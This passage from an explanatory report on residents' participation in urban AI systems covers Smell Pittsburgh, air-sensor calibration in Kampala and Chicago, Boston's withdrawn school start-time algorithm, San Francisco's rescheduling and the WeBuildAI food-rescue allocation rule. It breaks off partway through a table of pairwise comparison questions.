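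Consultation can be honest if a city promises only to read residents' comments and says plainly that officials will decide. It would be participation-washing to advertise co-design after signing a contract that fixed the design.

Sloane and colleagues were also concerned about work that nobody calls participation. People who use Google Maps provide the movement data behind its traffic predictions without pay, and often without noticing. Arnstein's ladder doesn't cover this, because it ranks people's power over a plan, not the value of what they contribute. Sloane and colleagues recommended asking such people for consent, letting them opt out and offering them compensation. They contrasted this "participation as work" with consultation, which is usually brief, and with "participation as justice", in which designers and communities build long partnerships for mutual benefit.

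Calling every driver with a phone a participant makes the word so broad that a city could claim thousands of participants just by switching on a sensor. The case for consent and payment is that somebody else profits from the drivers' data, which is true whether or not the drivers are called participants.

### An atlas of participatory AI

The largest collection of examples is more encouraging. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, assembled an atlas of 131 participatory AI projects, many of them from an earlier review of 95. The atlas records the stages of the project lifecycle at which people took part, and a project can appear at several:

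| Stage | Projects | Share of the 131 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

The low figures for training and model development could mean that developers keep those stages to themselves, or that residents had less reason to take part in them. Residents who have already persuaded a city to reduce overflows instead of complaints have made the most important choice about the model before anyone writes code. The atlas doesn't show which explanation is right, and an entry at a given stage doesn't show how much influence participants had there.

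People took part in problem formulation in 65% of the atlas's projects, but shaped the purpose of the system in only 10% of those in Delgado's review. Much of the difference probably comes from the rules for inclusion. Delgado and colleagues accepted papers that described using participatory techniques, however weak. Mushkani required documents showing a way for affected people, their representatives or front-line staff to influence decisions, and excluded projects that only collected data passively or tested a product on users. These stricter rules may also be why the atlas contains 39 community-led projects and only six public consultations.

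The atlas lists only participatory projects, so it can't show how common participation is. Its 131 projects would be about 13% of all AI projects if there were 1,000 worldwide, but only about 0.13% if there were 100,000. Finding another 131 wouldn't help, because the increase might only reflect better searching.

The searches were mainly in English and German, and 71 of the projects came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Kenya. A city that held excellent workshops but put nothing online would be missing. Mushkani warns against treating the collection as a census and marked 24 of the records for further review. The collection also covers healthcare, human rights and humanitarian work, so even the percentages within it don't describe urban projects specifically.

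### Sensor hosts and fault reporters

Some residents affect what a system does without having any say in how it works. Someone who hosts an air sensor, as Breeze's hosts did, may supply the reading that raises the pollution estimate for a whole street. Cardullo and Kitchin would place the host on the lowest rungs of their scaffold, as a data point, and Sloane and colleagues would classify hosting as work. The host has no authority on Fung's scale.

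A host who only provides a balcony and electricity for a sensor seems to have no influence over decisions. The sensor's reading changes the estimate, but the host doesn't choose what the reading is and can't decide what the city does about it. Hosts would have decision influence if they could choose where the sensors went, or if the city had agreed to respond when the readings passed a certain level.

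A resident who reports a pothole in an app is harder to place on Arnstein's ladder. Cardullo and Kitchin classify Dublin's app, Fix-Your-Street, as placation because a report proposes a change to the city crews' list of jobs. That placement is generous by Arnstein's standards, since her example of placation was a seat on a policy advisory board. Yet a report may achieve more than many advisory boards do, because the city may fill the pothole within days.

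A resident who reports a pothole can influence whether a crew visits it, but has no say in how the city ranks potholes. If the city trains a model on the reports, frequent reporters will skew it, as Mill Street did, without deciding to. The app therefore gives residents some influence over repairs but none over the system, and a city shouldn't cite the number of reports as evidence that residents helped to design it.

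### Sidewalk Labs in Toronto

Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, won a competition in October 2017 to plan Quayside, a 12-acre site on Toronto's waterfront. It worked with Waterfront Toronto, a public agency of the city, provincial and federal governments. The company proposed a district with sensors, adaptive traffic signals and other new technology, and held public meetings and workshops while planning it.

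Critics, including the technology campaigner Bianca Wylie, objected that the agency had chosen a company before the public had debated whether it wanted such a district or who should govern the data. In their view, residents at the meetings could discuss the details of a project whose main terms were already settled. Their suspicions grew in February 2019, when the Toronto Star reported that the company hoped to develop a much larger area and receive a share of the property taxes there. The master plan, published that June, covered 190 acres.

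Sidewalk Labs replied that it had consulted more than 21,000 people and that the plan was only a proposal, which the agency and the governments were free to reject. To address privacy concerns, it had also proposed an independent trust to oversee data from public spaces. The terms did prove negotiable, as the company had said. In October 2019 it agreed with Waterfront Toronto to return to the original 12 acres and to rely on existing public bodies and laws instead of the trust, which many critics had disliked. Sidewalk Labs withdrew in May 2020, saying that economic uncertainty had made the project unviable.

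The company's meetings were consultation, because it had no obligation to act on what people told it. The figure of 21,000 measures attendance, which Arnstein had criticized as a measure of participation. The agreement of October 2019 is much better evidence of influence, but it followed a public campaign and negotiations by a public agency, so it can't be attributed to the workshops alone. Toronto resembled the Model Cities in this way, since residents there usually gained power by demanding it. The withdrawal is weak evidence either way, because it came in the first months of the pandemic.

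### A short test

Three questions are usually enough to judge a claim of participation: which decision could residents change, when could they change it, and what evidence shows that they did? The answer to the first should name a specific decision, such as the choice of objective or the terms of the contract, because "the project" covers many decisions. Timing matters because there may be little left to change once a contract is signed.

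The best evidence that residents changed a plan is a record of the plan before and after their input, with the reasons for any difference. If the plan stayed the same, residents may have agreed with it, but the city would need to show that it would have accepted a different answer.

Suppose the council of the invented city publishes a draft weight of 0.3 in March, residents recommend 1 in April, and the council adopts 0.8 in May, citing their recommendation. The program switches from the efficient round to the even one at 0.6, so the residents have changed where the truck goes. If the council had raised the weight only to 0.5, the residents would have changed the weight but not the truck's route.

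## Residents as sources of data: air quality

Citizen sensing suits air quality because official monitoring stations are sparse. Chicago had eight until 2025, but a researcher quoted in The Chicago Reporter's *Chicago’s new air sensor network targets pollution inequities* said fine-particle levels can change five to eight times within one city block.

Residents who supply data may still have no say in how it is collected (which questions an app includes, or where sensors go), interpreted (how many complaints count as a pollution event) or used (whether an inspector visits a factory). Pittsburgh residents, who have reported bad smells through an app since 2016, had a part in only some of these decisions.

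### Cameras on a coke plant

The app grew out of an earlier project in Pittsburgh, where an action group wanted the local government to deal with pollution from a plant that made coke, a fuel derived from coal. *Community-Empowered Air Quality Monitoring System* (Hsu, Dille and colleagues, 2017) describes a website that researchers built with residents, which combined animated images of smoke with sensor readings, wind data and smell reports. Searching the camera footage by eye took a lot of work. According to a University of Amsterdam profile, Yen-Chia Hsu, who led the research, therefore developed an AI model that detected smoke automatically, so that residents could easily pick out clips.

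Residents had more control here than in most citizen sensing, since the model only did the searching and they could choose which evidence to present and what to argue from it.

### How Smell Pittsburgh works

Carnegie Mellon University's CREATE Lab released the Smell Pittsburgh app in autumn 2016. Until then, residents complained to the Allegheny County Health Department by phone or through its website. The department collected 796 complaints in 2016, and 45% had no location. The app collected 8,720 reports in 2017, all with locations (Hsu, Cross and colleagues, *Smell Pittsburgh*, 2019). The two totals aren't quite comparable, because about a fifth of all the app's reports rated the air as fine or nearly so.

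The system that they describe works in six steps:

1. A resident rates the smell from 1 ("just fine") to 5 ("about as bad as it gets") and can add a description and any symptoms. The phone records the time and place.
2. The app sends the report to the health department.
3. The report also appears on a public map, slightly displaced to protect privacy, alongside wind and fine-particle readings from official stations. Residents can see whether their neighbours smelled the same thing.
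4. A program combines past reports with hourly readings from the stations.
5. A model trained on those records predicts whether a "smell event" will occur in the next eight hours.
6. If it predicts one, the app sends users a notification that asks them to report what they smell.

Affected residents and local campaigners helped to design the rating scale and word the questions at a series of informal meetings. Because of feedback from health department staff, the app sends them every report, including the good ratings. The researchers defined a smell event as a total above 40 when all ratings of 3 or more across the chosen postcodes were added up over eight hours, so nine reports of the worst smell would be enough.

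Residents had real influence over how the app collected data, less over how the researchers interpreted it, and no authority over what the health department did with it.

### What the model could predict

Hsu and colleagues say their dataset covers 21 months, though its dates, 31 October 2016 to 27 September 2018, span almost 23. It combines the smell reports with readings from 12 official stations, which measured wind and pollutants including hydrogen sulfide, a gas that smells of rotten eggs. This gave 16,766 hourly examples, 8% of which came just before or during a smell event.

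The researchers trained models made of many decision trees, each of which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the readings. They trained each model on 48 weeks of data, tested it on the following week, then moved everything forward a week and repeated the process. Two scores summarise the results. Precision is the share of predicted events that happened, and recall is the share of actual events that the model predicted:

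| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts event or no event | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Predicts the total rating, then applies the threshold of 40 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

The version in the top row would give 13 false alarms in every 100 warnings and miss 41 of every 100 smell events. The other version would miss only 24 events but give 43 false alarms. Hsu and colleagues recommended the version with fewer false alarms, though someone with asthma might prefer the one that misses fewer events.

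The scores cover only the hours from 5 am to 7 pm, because people rarely report smells at night. One user wrote that strong sulfur smells often came in the middle of the night, but that logging in at 3 am made it harder to get back to sleep.

The researchers also built a single, simpler decision tree to explain the smells. In this tree, a combination of hydrogen sulfide and wind direction accounted for about 30% of smell events. The researchers had limited the inputs to hydrogen sulfide and wind, partly because of what residents told them at meetings, so this was not an independent discovery, and the analysis could not have identified another pollutant as a cause. It is still a good example of residents' knowledge shaping an analysis.

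### Notifications that change the data

Between January 2018 and June 2019 the app sent 71 notifications of predicted smell events. To see whether they affected reporting, Hsu and colleagues compared 69 correct predictions with 281 events the model had failed to predict. Users typically submitted 16 reports in the two hours after a correct prediction and three in the two hours after a missed event.

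Part of that gap could have other causes, such as the time of day or the level of pollution, so the researchers fitted a regression:

log(expected reports) = a + b × notification + effects of the other factors

The variable "notification" is 1 if the app sent one and 0 if it didn't, so a notification multiplies the expected number of reports by e^b. Without the other factors, b was 1.83, or 6.2 times as many reports. With them, it was 1.17, or 3.2 times as many. The effect had disappeared after four hours.

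Even the lower figure may be too high. The strongest events were probably the easiest to predict, and they would have attracted more reports anyway. An experiment that withheld notifications from a random group would settle the matter, but Hsu and colleagues thought that withholding information about air quality would be unethical and damage residents' trust.

If the notifications do work, they can also inflate the model's measured accuracy. For example, if the model predicts an event and the notification prompts 11 people to report a smell they would otherwise have ignored, each rating it 4, their reports total 44, which is enough for the prediction to count as correct. The app was sending these notifications for about two-thirds of the period used to test the models, so the precision of 0.87 may be somewhat too high. The lab also retrained the model every Sunday on the latest reports, including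 any that its own notifications had prompted.

### Who reported

By June 2019 the app had 6,670 users and 26,556 reports. The most active 9% of users had submitted 56% of the reports, while 45% of users had looked at the map without reporting anything. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the participants, about 1.3% of the area's residents, were too few to cover the city.

The team also surveyed users in spring 2018. Users' median confidence in their ability to do something about air pollution rose from 3.50 to 4.13 on a five-point scale. But respondents had to recall how confident they had been before using the app, and they received the survey through campaign groups. Only 25 gave usable answers, and all but one had at least a bachelor's degree. The result is reasonable evidence that the app encouraged people who were already campaigning, but little evidence of how it affected anyone else.

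The reports were also unevenly spread across the county. PublicSource's *Allegheny County plans to ramp up its efforts* found that the largest number came from Pittsburgh's East End. The county's main source of hydrogen sulfide, U.S. Steel's Clairton Coke Works, is elsewhere. Wind can carry the gas a long way, so the East End may well have smelled bad. But two people the reporter met near the plant said they were used to the smell or hardly noticed it, while some of those most bothered by it had moved from places such as Los Angeles.

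In Louisville, Kentucky, reports did cluster near a known source. *Resident Odor Reports and Differing Health Outcomes* (Rangel, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) studied 6,868 reports from Smell MyCity, a later version of the app for other US cities. Reports of industrial and chemical smells were most frequent in two areas near an industrial corridor called Rubbertown. Asthma rates there were 14.7% and 13.5%, compared with 11.3% across the county. The paper also lists cancer among the diseases more common in these areas, but its own figures show cancer rates below the county average in both. This comparison can't separate the effect of the air from that of poverty or age, though it could help a regulator decide where to investigate first.

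### How equal pollution can mislead a model

Suppose a factory stands between two districts, Hilltop and Riverside, with 10,000 residents each. On 30 days a year the wind carries its smell to Hilltop, and on another 30 days it carries an equally strong smell to Riverside. Hilltop has 100 app users and Riverside has 20. On a bad day, one in five users in the affected district sends a report with a rating of 4. The city uses Pittsburgh's rule that ratings adding up to more than 40 count as a smell event.

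| Wind blows towards | Bad days | Reports per day | Total rating | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilltop | 30 | 20 | 80 | Smell event |
| Riverside | 30 | 4 | 16 | No event |

Hilltop has five times as many users as Riverside, but because of the threshold, the records show 30 bad days in Hilltop and none in Riverside. A model trained on these records would learn that the factory smells only when the wind blows towards Hilltop. If it predicted all 30 of Hilltop's bad days and none of Riverside's, its precision and recall would both be 100% when developers tested it against the same reports, even though it would have missed half the actual bad days.

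Differences in tolerance have the same effect. If both districts had 100 users, but people in Riverside had grown used to the smell and rated it 2, the rule would exclude all their reports.

The city could divide each total by the number of users, which gives 0.8 per user in both districts. That works only if users in both districts are equally willing to report. Riverside also has only 20 users, so its result would swing whenever a few of them went on holiday. A sensor in each district would be a better check.

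Sensors can be unevenly spread if volunteers buy them. Suppose a city has two districts with average particle levels of 10 and 20 micrograms per cubic metre, and the true average for the city is 15. If eight of its ten sensors are in the cleaner district, the average reading will be 12, even if every sensor is accurate.

### Calibrating cheap sensors

Most cheap sensors estimate particle levels from the way particles scatter light. *Machine Learning for a Low-cost Air Pollution Network* (2019), a study of sensors in Kampala, Uganda, reports that, besides the problem of humidity, coarse dust wears the sensors out and they rely on assumptions about particle sizes that are probably wrong for the city.

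The simplest formula for calibrating a sensor against a more accurate reference instrument is a straight line:

corrected value = m × sensor reading + c

If a sensor reads 30 when the reference instrument reads 20, and 60 when the reference reads 35, multiplying its readings by 0.5 (m) and adding 5 (c) corrects them. A later reading of 50 then becomes 30. *Development of End-to-End Low-Cost IoT System for Densely Deployed PM Monitoring Network* (2022) used this method in India, with a week of readings taken every 30 seconds. Each sensor needed its own m and c, and the researchers had to repeat the process for each season.

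Calibrating hundreds of air quality sensors by moving expensive reference instruments to each one is a lot of work. In Kampala, researchers put some sensors on motorcycle taxis, whose drivers could park beside the fixed sensors. By comparing the two sets of readings, the team could pass a calibration from one sensor to another without moving the reference instruments. *Modelling calibration uncertainty in networks of environmental sensors* (2022) reports that, after calibration, a ten-minute average was still off by about 15 micrograms per cubic metre, in a city where the average level is roughly 30 to 60.

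Averaging a sensor's readings reduces the error if the errors are independent. A day contains 144 ten-minute periods, so an error of 15 in each reading would shrink to 15 ÷ √144, or about 1.3, in the daily average. But humid weather pushes all of a day's readings in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove a shared error. Residents can therefore trust a calibrated sensor more to compare one month with the next than to measure the air in a single ten-minute period, provided the calibration has been adjusted for the season.

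Some cities have no public reference station for calibrating sensors. Kigali, Rwanda, had none when researchers mounted sensors on electric motorcycles there, so *Detecting Urban PM2.5 Hotspots with Mobile Sensing and Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) compares streets with one another and doesn't rely on absolute PM2.5 levels. This method can identify the most polluted streets but can't show that a street exceeds a legal limit.

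Cheap sensors can detect pollution that official stations miss. *Performance of a Low-Cost Sensor Community Air Monitoring Network in Imperial County* reports that a community network in the California county was less precise than the official monitors but recorded more episodes of high pollution. The paper concludes that the official network had been under-reporting them. The higher count alone does not prove this, because less precise sensors also produce more false peaks.

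### Choosing sites in Chicago

Chicago's air-monitoring network, Open Air Chicago, is one of the largest networks of low-cost sensors in the world. It began with a dispute over the city's plan to move a scrap-metal shredder from a mostly white neighbourhood to a mostly Latino and Black one. Local campaigners filed a civil rights complaint with the US housing department in 2021, and the settlement two years later required the city to monitor the air more closely. The network started operating in autumn 2025 with 277 sensors. It will cost more than $4 million up to the start of 2030, or over $14,000 per sensor, according to Grist's *After a civil rights complaint, Chicago built the nation’s largest air monitoring*.

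Open Air Chicago is a monitoring network, not an AI system, but forecasting models depend on the kind of data it collects. Residents had limited influence over where the sensors went. Representatives of the Pilsen Environmental Rights and Reform Organization, a neighbourhood group, told The Chicago Reporter that for each sensor the city offered them three positions on a street, which they ranked after studying maps of traffic, past pollution and vulnerable residents. The group's president, Citlalli Trujillo, found it "a little disappointing" that they couldn't choose sites from their own knowledge of the area, but accepted that the city needed an even grid. The project's leader, Serap Erdal, gives a more positive account on the University of Illinois Chicago website. Erdal said that residents knew where trucks idled and where children and older people gathered, and that many sensors went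 near schools, daycares and hospitals as a result.

The city had good reason to limit residents' choice of sites, because the best-organised neighbourhoods might have ended up with the best coverage if each group had put sensors wherever it liked. Chicago instead put the sensors less than a mile apart and added more in industrial areas. Joint decisions can work, though. *Combining Community Engagement and Scientific Approaches in Next-Generation Monitor Siting* found that in Imperial County, where residents and researchers chose the sites together, residents consistently stressed the importance of scientific quality.

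Residents also helped shape how Chicago presents the data. A public website launched in August 2026 after surveys, focus groups and design sessions with residents and local organisations. *New website bridges science and community to help Chicagoans understand air quality* (Keister, 2026) reports that their feedback affected the site's languages, map layers and teaching materials. Marynia Kolak, who directs the lab that built the site, said community groups cared less about the size of the network than about local context, such as tree cover and the history of housing discrimination.

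Calibration is unfinished. The supplier applies one global correction to the particle readings. The City of Chicago's *Open Air Chicago Individual Measurements* says extra sensors at federal monitoring sites may lead to a local correction. The city also states that the data are not for regulatory purposes, so officials can't use them to take a polluting business to court. But the settlement allows officials to use the data to improve enforcement, shape policy and decide where to put official monitors. Anthony Moser of Neighbors for Environmental Justice, another group involved, told The Chicago Reporter that the city already knew air pollution was a problem: "More data is only the solution if the problem is not knowing what's happening."

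Campaigners had the most influence before the meetings about where to put the sensors. The network exists because they complained, whereas the meetings led only to sensors being moved along a street.

### Willingness to donate data

Residents may agree to supply data and still object to some of its uses. The Swiss study *Trust by Context, Not by Design* tested this with a chatbot that answered questions about upcoming votes. After using it, 205 people decided whether to donate their anonymised conversations to train an open-source AI model. Some saw a label that summarised where the data would go and how the project would protect it, while others read ordinary text. Some could only answer yes or no, while others could use a dashboard to limit how the project used their data.

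Overall, 91.7% agreed to donate, and neither the label nor the dashboard made a significant difference. The high rate left little room for either to raise it. The participants had also chosen to take part in a survey about a non-commercial project, in a country with high trust in institutions. The study therefore can't show whether more control would persuade people who distrust their city.

People who had the dashboard used it to restrict what the project could do, which is the more useful finding for citizen sensing. A high donation rate didn't mean that they accepted every use. Smell reports, like political questions, can reveal something private, since a report made at 6 am probably shows where somebody lives. Smell Pittsburgh lets users decide whether to give the health department their contact details, and the lab's research dataset replaces exact locations with postcodes. An air quality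 app could go further and let people share readings with a regulator but not, for example, with home insurers.

### What the health department did

In Pittsburgh, residents' data went mainly to the Allegheny County Health Department, which analysed the reports for trends, according to WHYY's *Carnegie Mellon’s Pittsburgh smells app goes nationwide*. Acting on the reports was harder, because even a large number of them can establish that a district smells without proving which plant is responsible. Jim Kelly, the department's deputy director for environmental health, told PublicSource that the department would need to prove where a smell came from before it could impose a fine, and that this could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in staff time.

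In July 2018, campaigners took a 230-foot printed scroll of more than 11,000 complaints from the app to a meeting of the county's Board of Health. Hsu and colleagues write that the scroll forced regulators to respond publicly, and they quote Kelly's promise of stricter standards for coke plants. But PublicSource reported that Kelly had already announced work on stricter rules at the board's 2 May meeting. The scroll can't have started that work, although the thousands of reports the department had received by then may have contributed to it.

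The app is still available, but since December 2021 the lab has sent reports to the department in bulk at the end of each day, with a geographical summary, according to CMU CREATE Lab's *Smell Pittsburgh* website. A daily batch is good enough for finding patterns but arrives too late for the department to send an inspector while the smell is still there. In March 2023 the department began publishing hydrogen sulfide readings that residents can follow, according to Deto's *Residents can track rotten egg smell in Allegheny County* (2023).

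### Cleaner air or better information

The air around Clairton has not clearly improved after ten years and thousands of reports, and the smell that residents complained about most is still there. By 19 November 2026, the county had recorded 98 violations of the state's hydrogen sulfide limit that year, up from 64 at the same point in 2025, according to GASP's *Stench, H2S Violations Return to Mon Valley* (2026). GASP, the Group Against Smog and Pollution, is a campaign group that helped to design the app. Its figure is equivalent to about two violations a week. PublicSource had described a long-run average of about one, but the two sources may not count violations in the same way. Weather that traps gas near the ground also affects the total, and nobody knows what the total would have been without the app.

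The earlier project is more likely than Smell Pittsburgh to have contributed to cleaner air. According to the University of Amsterdam profile, the coke plant's parent company decided in early 2016 to close it, and complaints and emergency-room visits then fell sharply. The cameras and website may have added to the pressure on the company, but companies also close plants for commercial reasons. Smell Pittsburgh can't have influenced the decision, because the lab released it months later.

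The evidence from Kampala links sensor data to policy, but not to cleaner air. AirQo, a project founded at Makerere University in 2015, combines low-cost sensors with AI and was a finalist for the 2026 Earthshot Prize (Serugo, 2026, *Makerere's AirQo named Earthshot Prize finalist*). Its sensors have located pollution hotspots and informed air quality regulations, but experts say that cleaner air will depend on enforcement (Tenywa, 2026, *Makerere’s sensors bring air-quality Monitoring to African cities*). *Examining Data-Driven Approaches for Clean Air Advocacy in a Changing Climate*, a review of clean air campaigns, also found reports that sensor data had contributed to Uganda's national standards, but it did not assess the strength of the evidence for that link.

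Chicago's network has been running for only about a year, too short a time to expect a measurable change. Its planned uses include guiding permits and identifying hotspots. To show the data's effect, the city could publish each decision that relied on them, such as a refused permit or a new truck route, with readings from the affected streets before and after. It could compare these with readings from nearby streets where nothing had changed, since weather can also improve air quality, as in a windy year.

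## Deciding what a system optimises: transport and deliveries

Residents' sensors can show a city which streets are polluted, but someone still has to decide how much longer a bus journey should take to keep traffic away from them. A route-planning program can't run until decisions like this are made. Its developers make them by setting an objective, and the program then searches for the plan that scores best against it.

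The objective is the most political part of such a program because it determines who gains when people's interests conflict. Whether people in the centre should wait longer so that people on the outskirts wait less is a question of values, unlike the accuracy of a travel-time estimate. The objective matters even more when the program searches thoroughly, because it will choose a plan that is slightly better on the listed goals even if that plan is far worse on something the objective leaves out.

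### Two bus plans

Suppose a city has 10,000 daily bus passengers and two possible plans:

| Plan | Average wait | Wait in the worst-served district |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| B | 13 minutes | 25 minutes |

The developers score each plan, and the lower score wins:

score = w × average wait + (1 − w) × wait in the worst-served district

Here w is the weight on the average, between 0 and 1. (In the truck example, w was the weight on the gap between districts.) The scores are:

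- Plan A: 10w + 40(1 − w) = 40 − 30w
- Plan B: 13w + 25(1 − w) = 25 − 12w

The city runs plan A if its score, 40 − 30w, is lower than plan B's, 25 − 12w, which happens when w is greater than 5/6. At a weight of 0.5, A scores 25 and B scores 19, so the city runs plan B. At 0.9, A scores 13 and B scores 14.2, so it runs plan A.

As with the truck's round, better data could correct the estimates but couldn't determine w. Suppose the same district is worst served under both plans, and 500 of the passengers live there. Switching from A to B would shorten the wait by 15 minutes for each of them and lengthen it by about four minutes for each of the other 9,500. Supporters of A could point out that it has the lower total waiting time. Supporters of B could reply that a 40-minute wait may lead somebody to lose a job, while four extra minutes is an annoyance. A study could test the claim about jobs,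 but the city would still have to decide how many small delays outweigh one lost job. A poll could find the weight that most passengers prefer, but 95% of them live outside the worst-served district, and the city would have to decide whether to adopt the majority's choice.

Developers can also add constraints, which are limits that no plan may break. A 30-minute limit on waits in any district would exclude plan A whatever the weight. If residents debated only the weight, their debate would then not change the result.

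### Boston's school buses

In the winter of 2016, Boston Public Schools launched a national competition for a better way to plan its bus routes, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* describes the team's algorithm, which assigns students to stops, combines the stops into routes and assigns a bus to each route. The district first used it in summer 2017 and cut its bus fleet by 7%. In *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), the law professor Ellen Goodman puts the saving from removing close to 50 routes at $3 million to $5 million a year.

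The district then asked the same team to help reset school start times. Start times affect bus costs because one bus can serve several schools if they open at different times. Boston's schools started at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, so a bus could make up to three morning runs. Parents and staff most often preferred a start between 8:00 and 8:30, but starting every school in that window would have required many more buses.

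According to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), 73% of secondary students started at or before 8:00 am, which paediatricians consider too early for teenagers. A third of elementary students didn't get out until 4:10 pm, and parents worried about young children walking home in the dark. The team planning the new start times had to balance later starts for teenagers, earlier finishes for young children, the needs of disabled students, lower costs and a fairer distribution of start times between racial groups.

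On 6 December 2017 the school committee approved the new policy, and the district published each school's start and finish times the following evening. The plan changed the times of 84% of the 125 schools. It raised the share of secondary students starting after 8:00 from 27% to more than 94%, and cut the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%.

### The protest and the withdrawal

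Some changes were much larger than the averages suggested. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that 17 schools, mostly for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier, and another five at least two hours later. The Mendell Elementary School would finish at 1:55 instead of 4:10, so working parents would need more than two extra hours of childcare each day.

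The Henderson School, which teaches children with and without disabilities together, would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30. One of its pupils was a three-year-old with a feeding tube, whose family already needed almost two hours to get out of the house. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile students, so parents couldn't understand why the Henderson's time had changed. One parent, Leslie Candy, told WBUR, "I question the human aspect of the algorithm."

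An online petition gained more than 4,500 signatures in under three days and eventually nearly 9,000. About 200 opponents attended a school committee meeting, some with signs reading "Families over algorithms". Five city councillors asked the district to reconsider. One of them, Michelle Wu, threatened to vote against the schools' budget and argued that no school's start time should move by more than an hour from one year to the next.

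The superintendent, Tommy Chang, first defended the policy as sound and offered to adjust the schedule. He then withdrew the new times altogether in a letter of 22 December, according to the Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018). WHDH's *Boston Public Schools announce they will not change school start times* quotes Chang admitting that the plan had disrupted families more than the district intended. Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All* reports that he left the job about six months later. The district kept the new bus routes but gave up a further saving of up to $15 million.

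### Late consultation or a blocked reform

The simplest explanation for the protest is that the district consulted families too late. Boston Public Schools did count 17 meetings and a survey that reached about 2,100 staff and the parents of about 7,500 students. But Goodman writes that these didn't effectively explain how particular students' times might shift, and that families had no chance to try out the model. They saw the actual times only after the committee had voted. Roy Karp, the father of the three-year-old at the Henderson, called the result a "fait accompli".

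The survey also had a weakness that more responses wouldn't have fixed. It covered only favourite times, so it didn't show whether a parent who preferred 8:15 would find 7:15 worse than 9:30, or how much a sudden two-hour change would matter to them. The protest was largely about the size of the changes.

Another explanation is that well-organised families blocked a fairer plan. Under the old times, white students were the only racial group who most commonly started between 8:00 and 9:00, with 39% doing so. The new plan would have given such a start to about 54% of students in each major racial group. Members of the MIT team noticed that most of the critics at the committee meeting came from wealthier parts of the city. The MIT professor Joichi Ito doubted that privileged families would give up good start times to help poorer ones, but thought people would have considered the plan better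 overall if they had understood its goals.

This explanation does not easily fit the plan's other opponents. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, called the change "shameful", and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice also opposed it. They argued that parents in low-wage jobs were least able to change their working hours and could not easily afford after-school care. At one YMCA, this care already cost more than $700 a month for two children. The district's analysis had found no link between the changes and race or income, but the same change in start time can be much harder for a poor family than for a rich one.

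The figures by race don't show a transfer from white families to others either, since the share of white students starting between 8:00 and 9:00 would also have risen, from 39% to 54%. Many families stood to lose affordable childcare and a familiar routine, which the figures on start times didn't measure. Ito's argument assumes that people who understood the objective would have agreed with it, but the civil rights groups seem to have understood it and thought it left something out.

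Late consultation is therefore the better explanation, but earlier consultation might not have produced an agreement. Goodman accepts that too many families might have rejected the changes however the district explained them, and that a plan with smaller changes would have been less equitable. The protesters were also not a representative sample. Many high school students and their parents welcomed the plan online, and nobody counted the families who would have gained from it but stayed at home. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) argues that the algorithm, if anything, made the conflict worse by making the choices stark.

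Residents could have discussed limits like Wu's one-hour limit before the vote. The developers could have added it as a constraint, run the program again, which took about 30 minutes, and reported how it affected spending, teenagers' sleep and fairness. But when Wu proposed it, the district had already finished the schedule and was defending it.

### A second attempt in San Francisco

Two members of the MIT team, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, tried a different approach in San Francisco with Zhen Lian of Yale. The city's school district asked for help in December 2020, after California had passed a law requiring later starts for older students. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works, the researchers used a simpler estimate of bus costs, so producing a schedule took tens of seconds instead of the 30 minutes it took in Boston. Officials could tick constraints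 in a spreadsheet, see the best schedules that met them, and try again.

The district had chosen new times by April 2021. The researchers' paper, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, reports that all 133 schools changed their schedules and that the district saves more than $5 million a year on transport.

Accounts differ on who used the tools. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) includes parents and principals among the people who explored the schedules. UVA Darden mentions policymakers, and INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) mentions district leaders. The school district's page (SFUSD, 2022) announces a spring 2022 survey of families' preferences, eight months after the change took effect. San Francisco is therefore good evidence for letting officials explore trade-offs, but weaker evidence for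 letting residents do so. Unlike Boston, the district also had the advantages of a legal deadline and of schools that were still teaching online when it chose the times.

In a survey of nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff, a majority approved of the changes, according to INFORMS, a professional association for operations research. That may be the number of people invited, because *Surprise?*, a student analysis of the survey (Patel, 2023), counts 6,304 responses. Satisfaction averaged 3.26 out of 5 but depended heavily on the start time each family got. Parents whose school got their first choice averaged 4.09, compared with 2.73 for their second choice and 1.84 for their third. African American families averaged 2.98, slightly below neutral. Even a schedule that most people accept gives some families a time they dislike, so someone still has to decide whose preferences to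 override, however fast the tool is.

### A delivery rule built by the people it affects

A food-rescue charity collects surplus food and delivers it to other organisations, and somebody has to choose which one receives each donation. Choosing the nearest saves the volunteer driver time, but a more distant one may need the food more. Without a deliberate rule, a few recipients can end up with most of the food. *Automating Food Drop* (2024) found this pattern in a similar service for rejected truckloads, where a manager made the matches by hand.

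In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff build the allocation rule for 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Each participant created a computer model of their own views, and the models then voted on the participants' behalf. In an earlier study with the charity, *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo had examined how such a service could be fair and motivating as well as efficient.

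Few people can say what weight they give to a minute of driving, but most can choose between two possible deliveries. The models therefore rely on pairwise comparison. Suppose the options differ in only two ways, the driving time in minutes and the number of days since the recipient's last delivery. The model gives each option a score:

score = a × days since last delivery − b × minutes of driving

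The participant doesn't choose a and b directly. A computer infers them from answers such as these:

| Question | Option 1 | Option 2 | Choice | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
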